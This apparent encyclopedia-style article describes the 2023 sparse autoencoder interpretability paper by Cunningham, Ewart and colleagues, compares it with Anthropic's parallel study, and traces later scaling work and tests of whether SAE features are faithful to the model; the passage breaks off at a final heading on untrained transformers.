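# Reception and influence of the 2023 sparse autoencoder paper by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues

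## The 2023 paper and Anthropic's parallel study

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs, Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey, is a paper in mechanistic interpretability, a field of machine learning that tries to reverse engineer trained networks. It presents a method for breaking a language model's internal numbers into parts that people can name. The method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild those numbers from a few active units. Less than three weeks after the paper came out, the AI company Anthropic published a very similar study of a different model, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues. SAEs have since become a popular tool in the field, and researchers, including several of the 2023 paper's authors, have tested how well the method's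 output matches what a model computes.

### Neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Most language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons called the MLP layer, where each number in the activation is the output of one neuron. Some neurons can be understood by finding what makes them fire, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and writes to, is even harder to interpret, because there is little reason to expect any single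 entry of it to match a property of the text.

*Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, offers one explanation. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model may need to represent far more properties of text than that. In this usage, a feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one property of the text. The superposition hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting these directions overlap. When one feature is active, it also registers weakly along every direction it overlaps with, and the network can tolerate this interference only if few features are active at a time. On this account, a neuron looks polysemantic because many feature directions run partly along its axis.

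If the hypothesis holds, an analyst could in principle recover the features by searching for a large set of directions where each activation is the sum of only a few. This is sparse dictionary learning, a problem that Bruno Olshausen and David Field worked on in the 1990s in research on vision. Techniques such as principal component analysis do not solve it, because they find at most as many directions as the space has dimensions.

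### How the sparse autoencoder works

Cunningham and colleagues approached the problem with an autoencoder, a network whose training target is its own input. The input x is one activation from the language model. The autoencoder computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

where M is a matrix whose rows are the features, b is a list of biases (one per feature), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first line is the encoder. It measures how far x points along each feature, adds the bias, and keeps only positive results, so c lists how active each feature is. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each feature by its entry in c and adds up the results to get x̂, the reconstruction of x. The number of rows in M is a free choice. For Pythia-70M, a small open model with a 512-dimensional residual stream, a ratio of 2 gives 1,024 features. The full set is the SAE's dictionary.

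Training adjusts M and b to minimise

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α · (sum of the entries of c)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and the constant α sets its weight. All rows of M have length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making the feature vectors longer and the entries of c smaller, with no gain in sparsity.

A case in two dimensions shows what the penalty does. Take three features, f1 = (1, 0), f2 = (0, 1) and f3 = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation x = (1.2, 1.6). There are two obvious ways to rebuild x exactly:

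- 2 · f3 = (1.2, 1.6), with entries of c that sum to 2.0
- 1.2 · f1 + 1.6 · f2 = (1.2, 1.6), with entries of c that sum to 2.8

The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so the loss is 2.0α in the first and 2.8α in the second. Training therefore favours the single feature.

The encoder still needs the right biases to produce that answer. The products of x with the three features are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, all positive. With biases of zero, all three features would fire and x̂ would be (2.4, 3.2), twice the right answer. Biases of −1.2, −1.6 and 0 silence the first two features and give x̂ = x. Cunningham and colleagues report that the learned biases are always negative in practice, so a feature fires only when x points along it by more than some threshold. A threshold can also silence a feature that should fire. With the same biases, the activation (1, 0), which is exactly f1, would leave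 f1 silent and be reconstructed as (0.36, 0.48). Three features in two dimensions are too crowded for one encoder to separate, but directions can overlap much less in a space of several hundred dimensions.

This procedure does not assign meanings to features, so the 2023 paper labelled them with a technique that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had published earlier that year for neurons. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each feature based on five text fragments on which the feature was highly active. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activations on ten other fragments, half of them highly activating and half random. The autointerpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. On average, SAE features scored higher than the alternatives the team tried, though the advantage shrank in later layers.

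### From an interim report to two papers

The direct predecessor of both studies is *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), an interim report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge from the AI safety company Conjecture. They built artificial data from features they had chosen, with twice as many features as dimensions, some features more common than others, and correlations between features. They then trained an SAE on the data and checked whether it found the original features, by taking the learned direction closest to each true feature and averaging the cosine similarities. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAE recovered the features almost completely. This came as a "slight surprise", because they had thought it might reconstruct the data well while learning the wrong directions. When they applied the method to the MLP activations of a small language model,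 the results looked different enough from those on the artificial data that they could not tell whether it had worked.

Other researchers quickly followed up on this work. According to Bricken and colleagues, Cunningham and Riggs (who also publishes as Logan Smith) partially replicated it, as did Huben. The replication post *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* released new code, because Conjecture's was proprietary, and mentions that Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had also replicated the results. Riggs then trained SAEs on one MLP layer and later the residual stream of a six-layer model, and Cunningham added the automated scoring.

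Anthropic turned to dictionary learning after first trying to build language models without superposition by forcing their neurons to fire sparsely. Even when only one neuron could fire at a time, the neurons stayed polysemantic, and Bricken and colleagues explain why with a small calculation. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and four equally likely features, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the model's average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is about 0.7. Training therefore favours firing for two features. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Anthropic reported that it was now concentrating on dictionary learning in ordinary trained models. It thanked Sharkey and colleagues for comments and leaned towards their SAE setup, but noted that SAEs had proved fragile and sensitive to training settings.

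Cunningham and colleagues posted their paper to the preprint server arXiv on 15 September 2023, 19 days before Anthropic published its own. Anthropic's paper cites theirs as a recent manuscript. Cunningham and colleagues revised the preprint on 19 September and again on 4 October, the day Anthropic's paper appeared, so the date on the latest version can make the two papers look simultaneous.

On arXiv, Cunningham, Ewart and Riggs share first authorship equally. Cunningham was the contact for questions about the automated scoring and the MLP results, Riggs for the studies of single features and the links between them, and Ewart for the experiment on indirect object identification, a test in which a model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Sharkey, by then at Apollo Research, connects the paper to the interim report. The conference version, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues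 (2024), has the same title and the same five authors, but lists Huben first and Ewart fourth. Citations to "Cunningham et al." and "Huben et al." therefore refer to the same work.

### How the two studies differ

Huben described the differences soon afterwards in a post, *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023). The table combines that comparison with details from the two papers.

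| | 2023 paper | Anthropic paper |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | One-layer model trained for the study |
| Parameters outside the token embeddings | 19 million and 300 million | About 200,000 (Huben's estimate) |
| Main activations studied | Residual stream, 512 or 1,024 dimensions | MLP layer, 512 neurons |
| Encoder and decoder | Tied weights | Untied weights |
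| Biases | Encoder only | Encoder and decoder |
| Features per dimension | 0.5 to 8 | 1 to 256 |
| Training activations | About 10 to 50 million | About 8 billion |
| Dead features | No treatment | Resampling during training |
| Models used for automated scoring | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Claude 2 |

Tied weights mean that the same matrix M appears in the encoder and the decoder, so one direction serves both to detect a feature and to write it back. Cunningham and colleagues expected the two directions to be nearly the same anyway. Tying them also halves the memory the SAE needs, and leaves no doubt about which direction to call the feature. Anthropic trained two separate matrices. In its notation the SAE is

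f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

where f plays the part of c. The decoder bias b_d shifts the origin: the SAE subtracts it from every activation at the start and adds it back at the end. The loss has the same two parts as before. Huben doubted that the available measures of interpretability were reliable enough to say which choice of weights was better.

The amount of training data differs far more, though the sources don't quite agree on how much the 2023 team used. Huben's post gives 10 million tokens for the team's own SAEs, while the paper's appendix gives 10 to 50 million activation vectors, with one to three passes over them. Each token yields one activation vector at a given layer, so the figures are comparable, and the post's matches only the bottom of the appendix's range. Anthropic used between 160 and 800 times as many activations and never repeated one. Bricken and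 colleagues considered the amount of data important because more data made their features subjectively "sharper" and many features are too rare to show up in a small sample.

Both teams ran into dead features, hidden units that never activate. A dead unit receives no training signal through ReLU, so it usually stays dead and wastes its place in the dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues left the problem for future work. Anthropic's team checked four times during training for units that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They gave each one a new direction, copied from an activation that the SAE was reconstructing badly, and small encoder weights so that it would not disturb the other units. Some of the remaining features still fired extremely rarely, and almost none of those were interpretable.

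The two choices probably mattered most in the MLP layers, where Cunningham and colleagues had mixed results. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score. In the residual stream, they could use at least four times as many features as dimensions before some became inactive. They also found that untied weights kept more MLP features active. Anthropic used untied weights, resampling and far more data, and obtained thousands of usable features from an MLP layer. But it also used a much smaller language model, so the comparison does not show which of these changes made the difference.

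Both teams inspected features by hand, used automated scoring, and changed single features inside the model to see how its predictions changed. When the 2023 team removed a feature that fires on apostrophes, the model became less likely to predict the "s" that often follows one. When Anthropic held a feature for Arabic script at a high value, its model wrote Arabic. Only the 2023 team traced features from layer to layer, which was impossible in Anthropic's one-layer model. According to its own summary of *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic had a person score features and neurons without knowing which were which, and the features scored much higher.

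### Credit and corroboration

Each team acknowledged the other's work. Bricken and colleagues called the 2023 paper and the posts that led up to it a "parallel investigation by our colleagues", meaning researchers outside Anthropic. They described this work as a response to Anthropic's *Toy Models* paper and wrote that they were excited by how many findings agreed. They also credited Sharkey and colleagues with focusing on dictionary learning, and SAEs in particular, when Anthropic was exploring it as one of several approaches. Cunningham and colleagues describe their method as building on Sharkey and colleagues' interim report. Huben wrote that both teams had followed the report's lead, but added that he did not know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. He called the overlap "a form of replication".

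The acknowledgements show that the groups were in contact throughout. Bricken had commented on the interim report. Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to Anthropic's paper, gave feedback on a draft of the 2023 paper, and Cunningham, Riggs, Huben and Ewart commented on Anthropic's draft. The idea had a common source, but the teams used separate language models and training runs and chose their layers separately.

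Because the two projects were separate, a programming error in one or a peculiarity of the Pythia models is unlikely to explain the readable features in both. The basic finding also does not depend on tied weights or on scoring by GPT models, since Anthropic used neither. Together, the studies support the claim that an SAE trained on the activations of a small transformer yields directions that are, on average, easier to describe than single neurons or single entries of the residual stream. They replicate each other only loosely, because neither team repeated the other's main experiment on the same kind of layer. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, came closer to replicating Anthropic's experiment. In a comment published with the Anthropic paper, Nanda reported training an SAE on the MLP layer of another one-layer model and finding that a significant fraction of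 its features were interpretable.

Agreement between the studies is much weaker evidence that the language models use these features, because both SAEs learned under the same kind of penalty. In the two-dimensional example, suppose f1 stands for the word "the" and f2 for a passage about physics. The loss is lower when the SAE uses f3, a combined feature for "the" in physics, even if the language model keeps the two properties separate. Bricken and colleagues ran into this problem when they found hundreds of separate features for "the" in different contexts. They suspected that the model does represent some of these combinations, but acknowledged that the penalty might be pushing the SAE too far towards sparsity. A second SAE with the same penalty would tend to split "the" in the same way, so its agreement could not show which combinations the model represents.

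The autointerpretability scores used in both studies have a similar weakness. They measure how well a description predicts when a feature fires, but a feature can be predictable without playing any part in the model's computation. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later found broadly similar SAE quality metrics for trained transformers and untrained ones with random weights. Anthropic's blinded human ratings guard against errors by the scoring model, but they too measure how easily people can interpret a feature. The experiments that changed features inside the model come closer to testing what it uses. However, the teams had picked the apostrophe and Arabic features for close study, and these may not be typical of the thousands of others in the same dictionaries.

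## How the method spread and was scaled up

### First responses and releases

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues announced their 2023 paper on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. One commenter asked whether they had looked for similar ideas in the wider academic literature, and listed seven earlier works, mostly on making networks sparse during training. The author who replied had mainly searched for ways to decompose the activations of trained models, and promised to add more background. The paper's October 2023 revision cites three of the seven. Two of the other four use a rule called k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. OpenAI built its sparse autoencoders around the same rule in 2024.

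Another commenter praised the circuit analysis, in which the team took a feature that predicts closing parentheses, switched off the previous layer's features one at a time, and ranked them by how far the target feature's activation fell. The commenter hoped to see more of this, including work that reads such connections directly from the model's weights. One author replied that the nonlinearity in the MLP layer was an obstacle, because multiplying a feature's direction by the layer's weights does not show which features the layer will output.

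A third reader asked about independent component analysis (ICA), an older method for splitting data into components. The paper had already tested ICA and found it the best of the alternatives to SAEs. The author replied that the team had found no working version of ICA for graphics processors, so they had fitted it to about a million examples, 10 to 50 times fewer than the SAEs received. This difference could explain some of the SAEs' lead over ICA. The author was unsure how much additional data would help, since ICA cannot find more directions than the space has dimensions.

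The paper linked to code for repeating its experiments. In a forum exchange after Anthropic's paper came out, the team said they planned to share trained dictionaries for at least the two Pythia models, and a reader suggested a cleaner codebase with some of Anthropic's tricks, such as resampling. One author then linked to residual-stream dictionaries for both models, a notebook for inspecting them and some simple training code, but wanted to add Anthropic's tricks before announcing the release more widely. Within weeks, then, Anthropic's paper was also influencing the team's work.

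Cunningham and colleagues presented the work as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted the paper as a poster for 2024.

### Separate directions for detecting and writing

Tied weights were the first part of the 2023 design to fall out of use. In October 2023 Neel Nanda published a longer account of his replication of Anthropic's experiment and agreed with Anthropic that the encoder and decoder do different jobs. For each feature, the decoder needs the direction that the feature adds to the activation, while the encoder needs a direction whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's strength. One direction could do both jobs if all features were at right angles, but under superposition they overlap, so a good detector for one feature has to correct for the others.

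Take f1 = (1, 0) and f3 = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example. When only f3 is active, at strength 2, the activation is (1.2, 1.6). A tied SAE detects f1 by multiplying the activation by f1 itself:

1 · 1.2 + 0 · 1.6 = 1.2

This is a false reading, since f1 is absent. The detector (1, −0.75) gives

1 · 1.2 − 0.75 · 1.6 = 0

and it still reads 1 when f1 is active alone at strength 1. The tied SAE could remove the false reading with a bias of −1.2, but then it would miss f1 at any strength up to 1.2. The better detector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with f1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

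Nanda trained an SAE on an MLP layer with untied weights, so each feature's encoder and decoder directions could differ. The median cosine similarity between them was 0.5, excluding a large group of features that almost never fired. This is strong evidence against tying the weights for that layer, but weaker evidence against tying them for the residual stream, where Cunningham and colleagues had seen no loss of performance from tied weights.

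Later teams also untied the encoder and decoder weights of autoencoders trained on the residual stream, but often still tied them at initialization. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI's main paper on the subject, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues set the encoder equal to the transposed decoder at the start of training, then let the two diverge. Google DeepMind later did the same.

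### Keeping features alive

About 60% of the features in Nanda's SAE fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Their encoder directions were nearly identical, and a second SAE trained from a different random start learned the same direction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) proposed that the sparsity penalty was suppressing these features before they learned a useful output direction. Whenever one fired, training pushed it to fire less. Some neurons have nearly the same small value on all text, so a weight on them acts like a constant, and on this account training used those weights as an extra negative bias. Because this happened to all the failing features, they ended up pointing the same way.

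Anthropic's next remedy after resampling was ghost gradients, an artificial training signal for units that have stopped firing. Joseph Bloom used them to train a set of open SAEs on GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), Bloom reports that training an SAE with 50,000 features on 1 billion tokens had taken 20 hours, but that 3 hours were now enough to train one of similar quality with 25,000 features on 300 million tokens. Bloom credits several pieces of advice for this, including ghost gradients. The second run took about a seventh of the computation and time, so Bloom saved time by getting similar quality from a smaller run. Anthropic found ghost gradients a big improvement on one-layer models, but saw little difference in its first experiments on larger ones.

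Dead features became more of a problem as dictionaries grew. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. About 2% of the features were dead in the SAE with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million.

OpenAI had more success at reducing the number of dead units. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of units could die without precautions. They started the encoder as a copy of the decoder and added a term to the loss that trains a group of dead units to reconstruct the error x − x̂ left over after the SAE has rebuilt an activation. The dead units therefore receive a training signal again and are pushed to learn what the active features have missed. In OpenAI's largest SAE, with 16 million features, only 7% were dead.

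### Sparsity without shrinkage

The sparsity penalty also makes active features come out too weak, an effect known as shrinkage. Suppose that a single feature of length 1 is active at strength a, and the SAE assigns it strength c. The loss is

(a − c)² + αc

which is lowest at c = a − α/2. With a = 2 and α = 0.4, training therefore prefers 1.8 to the correct value of 2.

Wright and Sharkey, a co-author of the 2023 paper, suggested that fine-tuning some of the SAE's parameters without the penalty could resolve this problem, and Anthropic welcomed the suggestion. Anthropic had tried a different penalty, which levels off for strongly active features. This gave a much better balance between sparsity and accuracy by the usual measures, but the features were much harder to interpret, and Anthropic dropped the idea.

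Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind split the encoder into two parts in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). A gate selects which features are active, and a second part estimates how strongly. The encoder outputs the estimate where the gate is open and zero elsewhere. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer pulls the estimates down. An extra loss term trains the gate to select features that help reconstruct the activation. Both parts use the same directions with separate scales and biases, which adds very few parameters.

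"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" tested gated SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. The gated SAEs typically needed half as many active features as ordinary SAEs for comparable accuracy, even though the ordinary SAEs had 50% larger dictionaries to equalise training compute. In a blinded comparison of 342 features, raters found the gated features slightly more interpretable, but the difference could have been due to chance.

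OpenAI removed the penalty altogether. Its encoder multiplies the activation by every detector, keeps the k largest results and sets the rest to zero:

c = TopK(Wₑ(x − b))

The loss is then just the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues took this k-sparse design from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey.

In the two-dimensional example, the products of the activation (1.2, 1.6) with f1, f2 and f3 are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With k = 1 and no biases, only f3 stays active, at strength 2.0, and the reconstruction is exact. For the activation (1, 0), the products are 1, 0 and 0.6, so only f1 stays active, at strength 1, and the reconstruction is again exact. With the biases that gave the right answer for the first activation, the original encoder set f1 to zero for the second.

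A k-sparse SAE has the drawback of using the same number of features, k, for every token. If f1 and f2 are both active at strength 1, the products for f1, f2 and f3 are 1, 1 and 1.4, so an SAE with k = 1 wrongly picks f3. In practice k is much larger, often between 32 and 128. Gao and colleagues found that k-sparse SAEs rebuilt activations about as accurately as gated SAEs and more accurately than ordinary ones at the same sparsity, by a margin that grew with dictionary size.

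### From Pythia to commercial models

The main Pythia-70M dictionaries in the 2023 paper had 1,024 features each, and it was unclear whether the method would work on large models. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues, now including Cunningham, reported dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, trained on the residual stream halfway through the model. The largest had about 12 million features after dead ones were excluded, more than 11,000 times as many as a Pythia dictionary. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and many others each respond to one concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text.

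OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 followed in June 2024, with 16 million features trained on 40 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy, and that larger dictionaries take more tokens to train.

Both commercial models are closed, so outside researchers could not repeat this work on them. Google DeepMind built SAEs for Gemma, its family of open models. The first suite, Gemma Scope, came out in July 2024. According to a summary of *Gemma Scope*, the suite has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, covering every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and some layers of the largest. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that training them took about 15% of the computing power used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

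Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, appeared in December 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) believed it to be the largest open-source release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. It includes SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with up to about 1 million features each at four selected layers (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). It also includes transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. If the analyst holds the model's attention patterns fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder features is linear, which removes the obstacle raised in the LessWrong thread. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, has pages for more than 64 million features from this release. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the Google DeepMind team had by then made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

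Alibaba's Qwen team published a suite of similar scope in May 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides 544 SAEs, with about 37 million features in total, for all layers of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters. It uses the k-sparse design and the remedy for dead features that OpenAI developed, and almost none of its features are dead. Smaller groups and individuals have added SAEs for other open models, and Neuronpedia lists some for Llama 3.3 70B, Olmo 3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

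| SAEs | Date | Language model | Features per dictionary | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 paper | September 2023 | Pythia-70M | 1,024 | At most about 50 million activations |
| Anthropic | May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1, 4 and 34 million | Length of the largest run set by scaling laws |
| OpenAI | June 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million | 40 billion tokens |
| Gemma Scope | July 2024 | Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | From about 16,000 | About 20 pebibytes of stored activations for the suite |
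| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 110 petabytes of stored data for the suite |
| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 35B | About 33,000 to 131,000 | Samples of Qwen's own pretraining data |

Part of the growth in the number of features reflects larger language models, whose activations have more dimensions. The 1,024 features for Pythia-70M amount to 2 per dimension, against 16 or 64 in Qwen-Scope, so the increase is far smaller by this measure. Training data also grew, even for the same model. EleutherAI, the open research group to which the 2023 paper's three first authors belonged, later released new SAEs for Pythia-70M. According to *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), these were trained on 8.2 billion tokens, over 160 times the upper end of the 2023 team's range.

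### How much of this is due to the 2023 paper

The most direct acknowledgement is in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, published in April 2024. The team placed its SAEs in the residual stream of GPT-2 XL, inspired by the success of such SAEs on GPT-2 Small in Bloom's work and on Pythia in the 2023 paper. The paper's influence here was on one design choice and was shared with Bloom's work. Anthropic also moved from the MLP layer to the residual stream for Claude 3 Sonnet, but Templeton and colleagues say they did so because it required less computation and helped with features spread over several layers.

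Most later papers cite the two 2023 studies together. *Qwen-Scope* cites both when introducing SAEs as a promising tool, and McDougall and colleagues describe both as "initial work" that combined ReLU with a sparsity penalty. Such citations show that researchers regard the two papers as the start of this line of work, but not how much influence each paper had separately.

The technical details of later work point more to Anthropic's influence than to that of Cunningham and colleagues. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI and Rajamanoharan and colleagues both took their baseline SAE, including the untied weights and the decoder bias, from Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. Gao and colleagues do cite Cunningham and colleagues, along with three other works, for the practice of putting an SAE's reconstruction back into the language model and measuring how the model's predictions change.

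In their acknowledgements, Cunningham and colleagues thank Leo Gao for feedback, and Jeff Wu and Henk Tillman of OpenAI for discussions. All three co-wrote OpenAI's 2024 paper. They also thank Arthur Conmy, who went on to work on gated SAEs and both Gemma Scope releases. These researchers knew the project, but that alone does not show that it influenced their work.

In a later LessWrong review of Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, a researcher whose own work was shaped by SAEs attributes the method's importance "in substantial part" to that paper. The reviewer cites its early evidence that the technique worked, its useful concepts and its practical advice on training. This is one person's opinion, and the reviewer does not compare the two studies. Later work does support the point about training advice, since other teams started from Anthropic's design and even Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues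 planned to adopt its tricks.

Citation counts are a poor measure of the paper's influence, partly because the preprint and the published version list the authors in different orders, which splits the citations between them. The OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Qwen papers, for example, all cite the preprint. The count for either version alone is too low, and the sum of the two double-counts any paper that cites both. Even a correct total would include the many papers that cite the work only alongside Anthropic's.

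## Tests of whether the features are faithful to the model

An SAE can misrepresent a language model by losing information the model needs, or by breaking the activations into parts that people find easy to describe but the model does not use. Retraining an SAE can also produce a different set of features, which would make it hard to call any one set the model's features. The 2023 paper has some evidence on each of these points, and later researchers, including Huben and Sharkey, tested them more directly.

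### Evidence in the 2023 paper

To see how much information their SAE lost, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions and ran the rest of the model. Its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 25 to 40, so the reconstructions had clearly lost information that the later layers use. A model with a perplexity of 25 is about as uncertain about the next token as one choosing evenly among 25 tokens.

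The autointerpretability scores were more encouraging, at least in the early layers. The team scored 150 features per method, and on average the SAE beat random directions, principal components and single entries of the residual stream. ICA, an older method, had caught up by layer 4, and in the last layer the SAE had almost no advantage. The team suggested that features in later layers may be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 did not see when it wrote the descriptions. ICA also used less data, about 4 million residual-stream activations according to the paper. (An author gave a figure of a million on LessWrong, which matches the paper's number for MLP layers.) Scores varied a lot between features. The first five in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

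The experiment on indirect object identification tested whether the model uses the features. In the sentence "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should answer "Bob". The team ran the model on a second version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", recorded how active each feature was, and then moved selected features in the first sentence to their values from the second:

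x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) · fⱼ

Here cⱼ is the activation of feature fⱼ in the "Bob" sentence, c̄ⱼ is its activation in the "Vanessa" sentence, and the sum runs over the features chosen for editing. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, editing these features brought the model's predictions close to those for "Vanessa" with fewer and smaller edits than the same procedure needed with principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

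This test is the paper's best evidence of faithfulness, because it measures how the model responds to edited activations rather than how they look to a reader. But it covers one task and 50 test examples, and principal components are a weak baseline. The sparser dictionaries also reconstructed the activations less accurately, so they could not bring the predictions as close to the target.

If every activation were the sum of about 20 true features, the reconstruction error should fall quickly until the SAE could use 20 features at a time, and then level off. In the appendix, Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth curve with no such "knee". They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition, but thought that confirming it would take many more experiments.

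### How much information goes missing

Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of forum posts, argues that the usual way of reporting reconstruction quality hides how much is lost. Many papers give the "loss recovered", which compares the damage from inserting the SAE with the damage from replacing the activations with zeros. One reply gives an example. Suppose that the model's prediction loss is 2 normally, 3 with the SAE inserted and 13 with zeros. The SAE then recovers

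(13 − 3) / (13 − 2) ≈ 91%

of the loss, although an increase from 2 to 3 makes a language model far worse. (Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the 2023 paper's result was an increase of about 0.47.)

Bushnaq prefers to measure the damage by how much compute it would take to train a model that performs as badly as the one running on SAE reconstructions. The best result Bushnaq knew of was OpenAI's 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4, at about 10% of the original model's training compute. Bushnaq guessed that most others were between 1% and 10%, or worse. These figures are for one SAE at one layer, and tracing a computation through the model requires several. Another reply pointed out that the conversion is rough because it depends on scaling curves that are hard to estimate. Still, a loss this large means that an explanation built only from SAE features leaves out much of what makes a large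 model better than a small one.

### Looking for known features in a board game

Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model, so an SAE can't be checked against them. In 2024 Huben therefore used OthelloGPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves from transcripts of the board game Othello. Researchers already knew that its activations encode the board. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, can detect whether a square is empty, holds the current player's piece or holds the opponent's.

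The board has 64 squares with three possible states each, which gives 192 properties to detect. Huben's probes could detect 180 of them, all except those of the four central squares. A property counted as detected if, in at least 90% of random pairs of positions, one with the property and one without, the probe gave a higher reading to the position with it. Huben then trained an SAE with the 2023 paper's architecture, including tied weights and two features per dimension. Nine of its features met the same standard, and all nine detected empty squares. Commenters suggested untied weights and earlier layers, and these changes raised the count to 33.

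One commenter thought the SAE was badly undertrained, since longer training still improved it a lot, and suggested using 10 or 100 times as much data. The model was also in question, because Huben had trained it from scratch and it got 5% of its moves wrong, compared with 0.01% for the original OthelloGPT. However, another group trained SAEs on the original model and found much the same thing, so the weaker model is unlikely to explain the result.

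Other commenters doubted that single squares were the right features to look for, since the sparsity penalty could favour features for common patterns of squares, much as a language model feature can represent "the" in physics texts. Huben found one such feature, which fires when the five squares from F2 to F6 are all white. Part of Huben's point was that a network can contain a representation that people understand while an SAE yields different features that people also understand.

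Another group later tried a looser standard on chess and Othello models. They accepted a feature if some square was in a particular state at least 95% of the time when the feature fired, even if the feature missed most other cases of that state. By combining many such features, they reconstructed far more of the board than with SAEs trained on untrained networks, but less than with linear probes. So part of the board that Huben could not find was probably spread over features for patterns, and part was probably missing from the SAE features.

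### The indirect object task again

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used the same task as the 2023 paper, indirect object identification, but with a different model, GPT-2 Small. They studied its attention heads, which move information between tokens, instead of the residual stream. Earlier research had identified the heads that solve the task and the information they use: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first.

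This allowed them to build a dictionary by hand as a standard of comparison. To get the direction for "the answer is John", for example, they averaged a head's activations over all sentences where this is true and subtracted the average over all sentences. Each activation is then approximately the overall average plus three directions, one per piece of information. Replacing the real activations with these sums preserved most of the model's ability to do the task, and swapping one direction for another changed the intended information without affecting the rest.

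They then tested whether an SAE could make the same edits by removing one feature and adding another. Ordinary SAEs did much worse than the handmade dictionary. Gated and k-sparse SAEs came close to it, especially when the researchers picked the features that worked best for each edit, regardless of what those features seemed to mean. But these SAEs were trained on sentences from the task itself. Ordinary SAEs trained on general text, as the 2023 team's were, did even worse.

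The two results are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues showed that SAE features beat principal components on this task, and Makelov and colleagues measured how far an SAE of the same general type falls short of a dictionary built with knowledge of the answer. The later designs appear to close much of that gap, but nobody can build such a dictionary for most of what a language model does.

### Scores from untrained transformers

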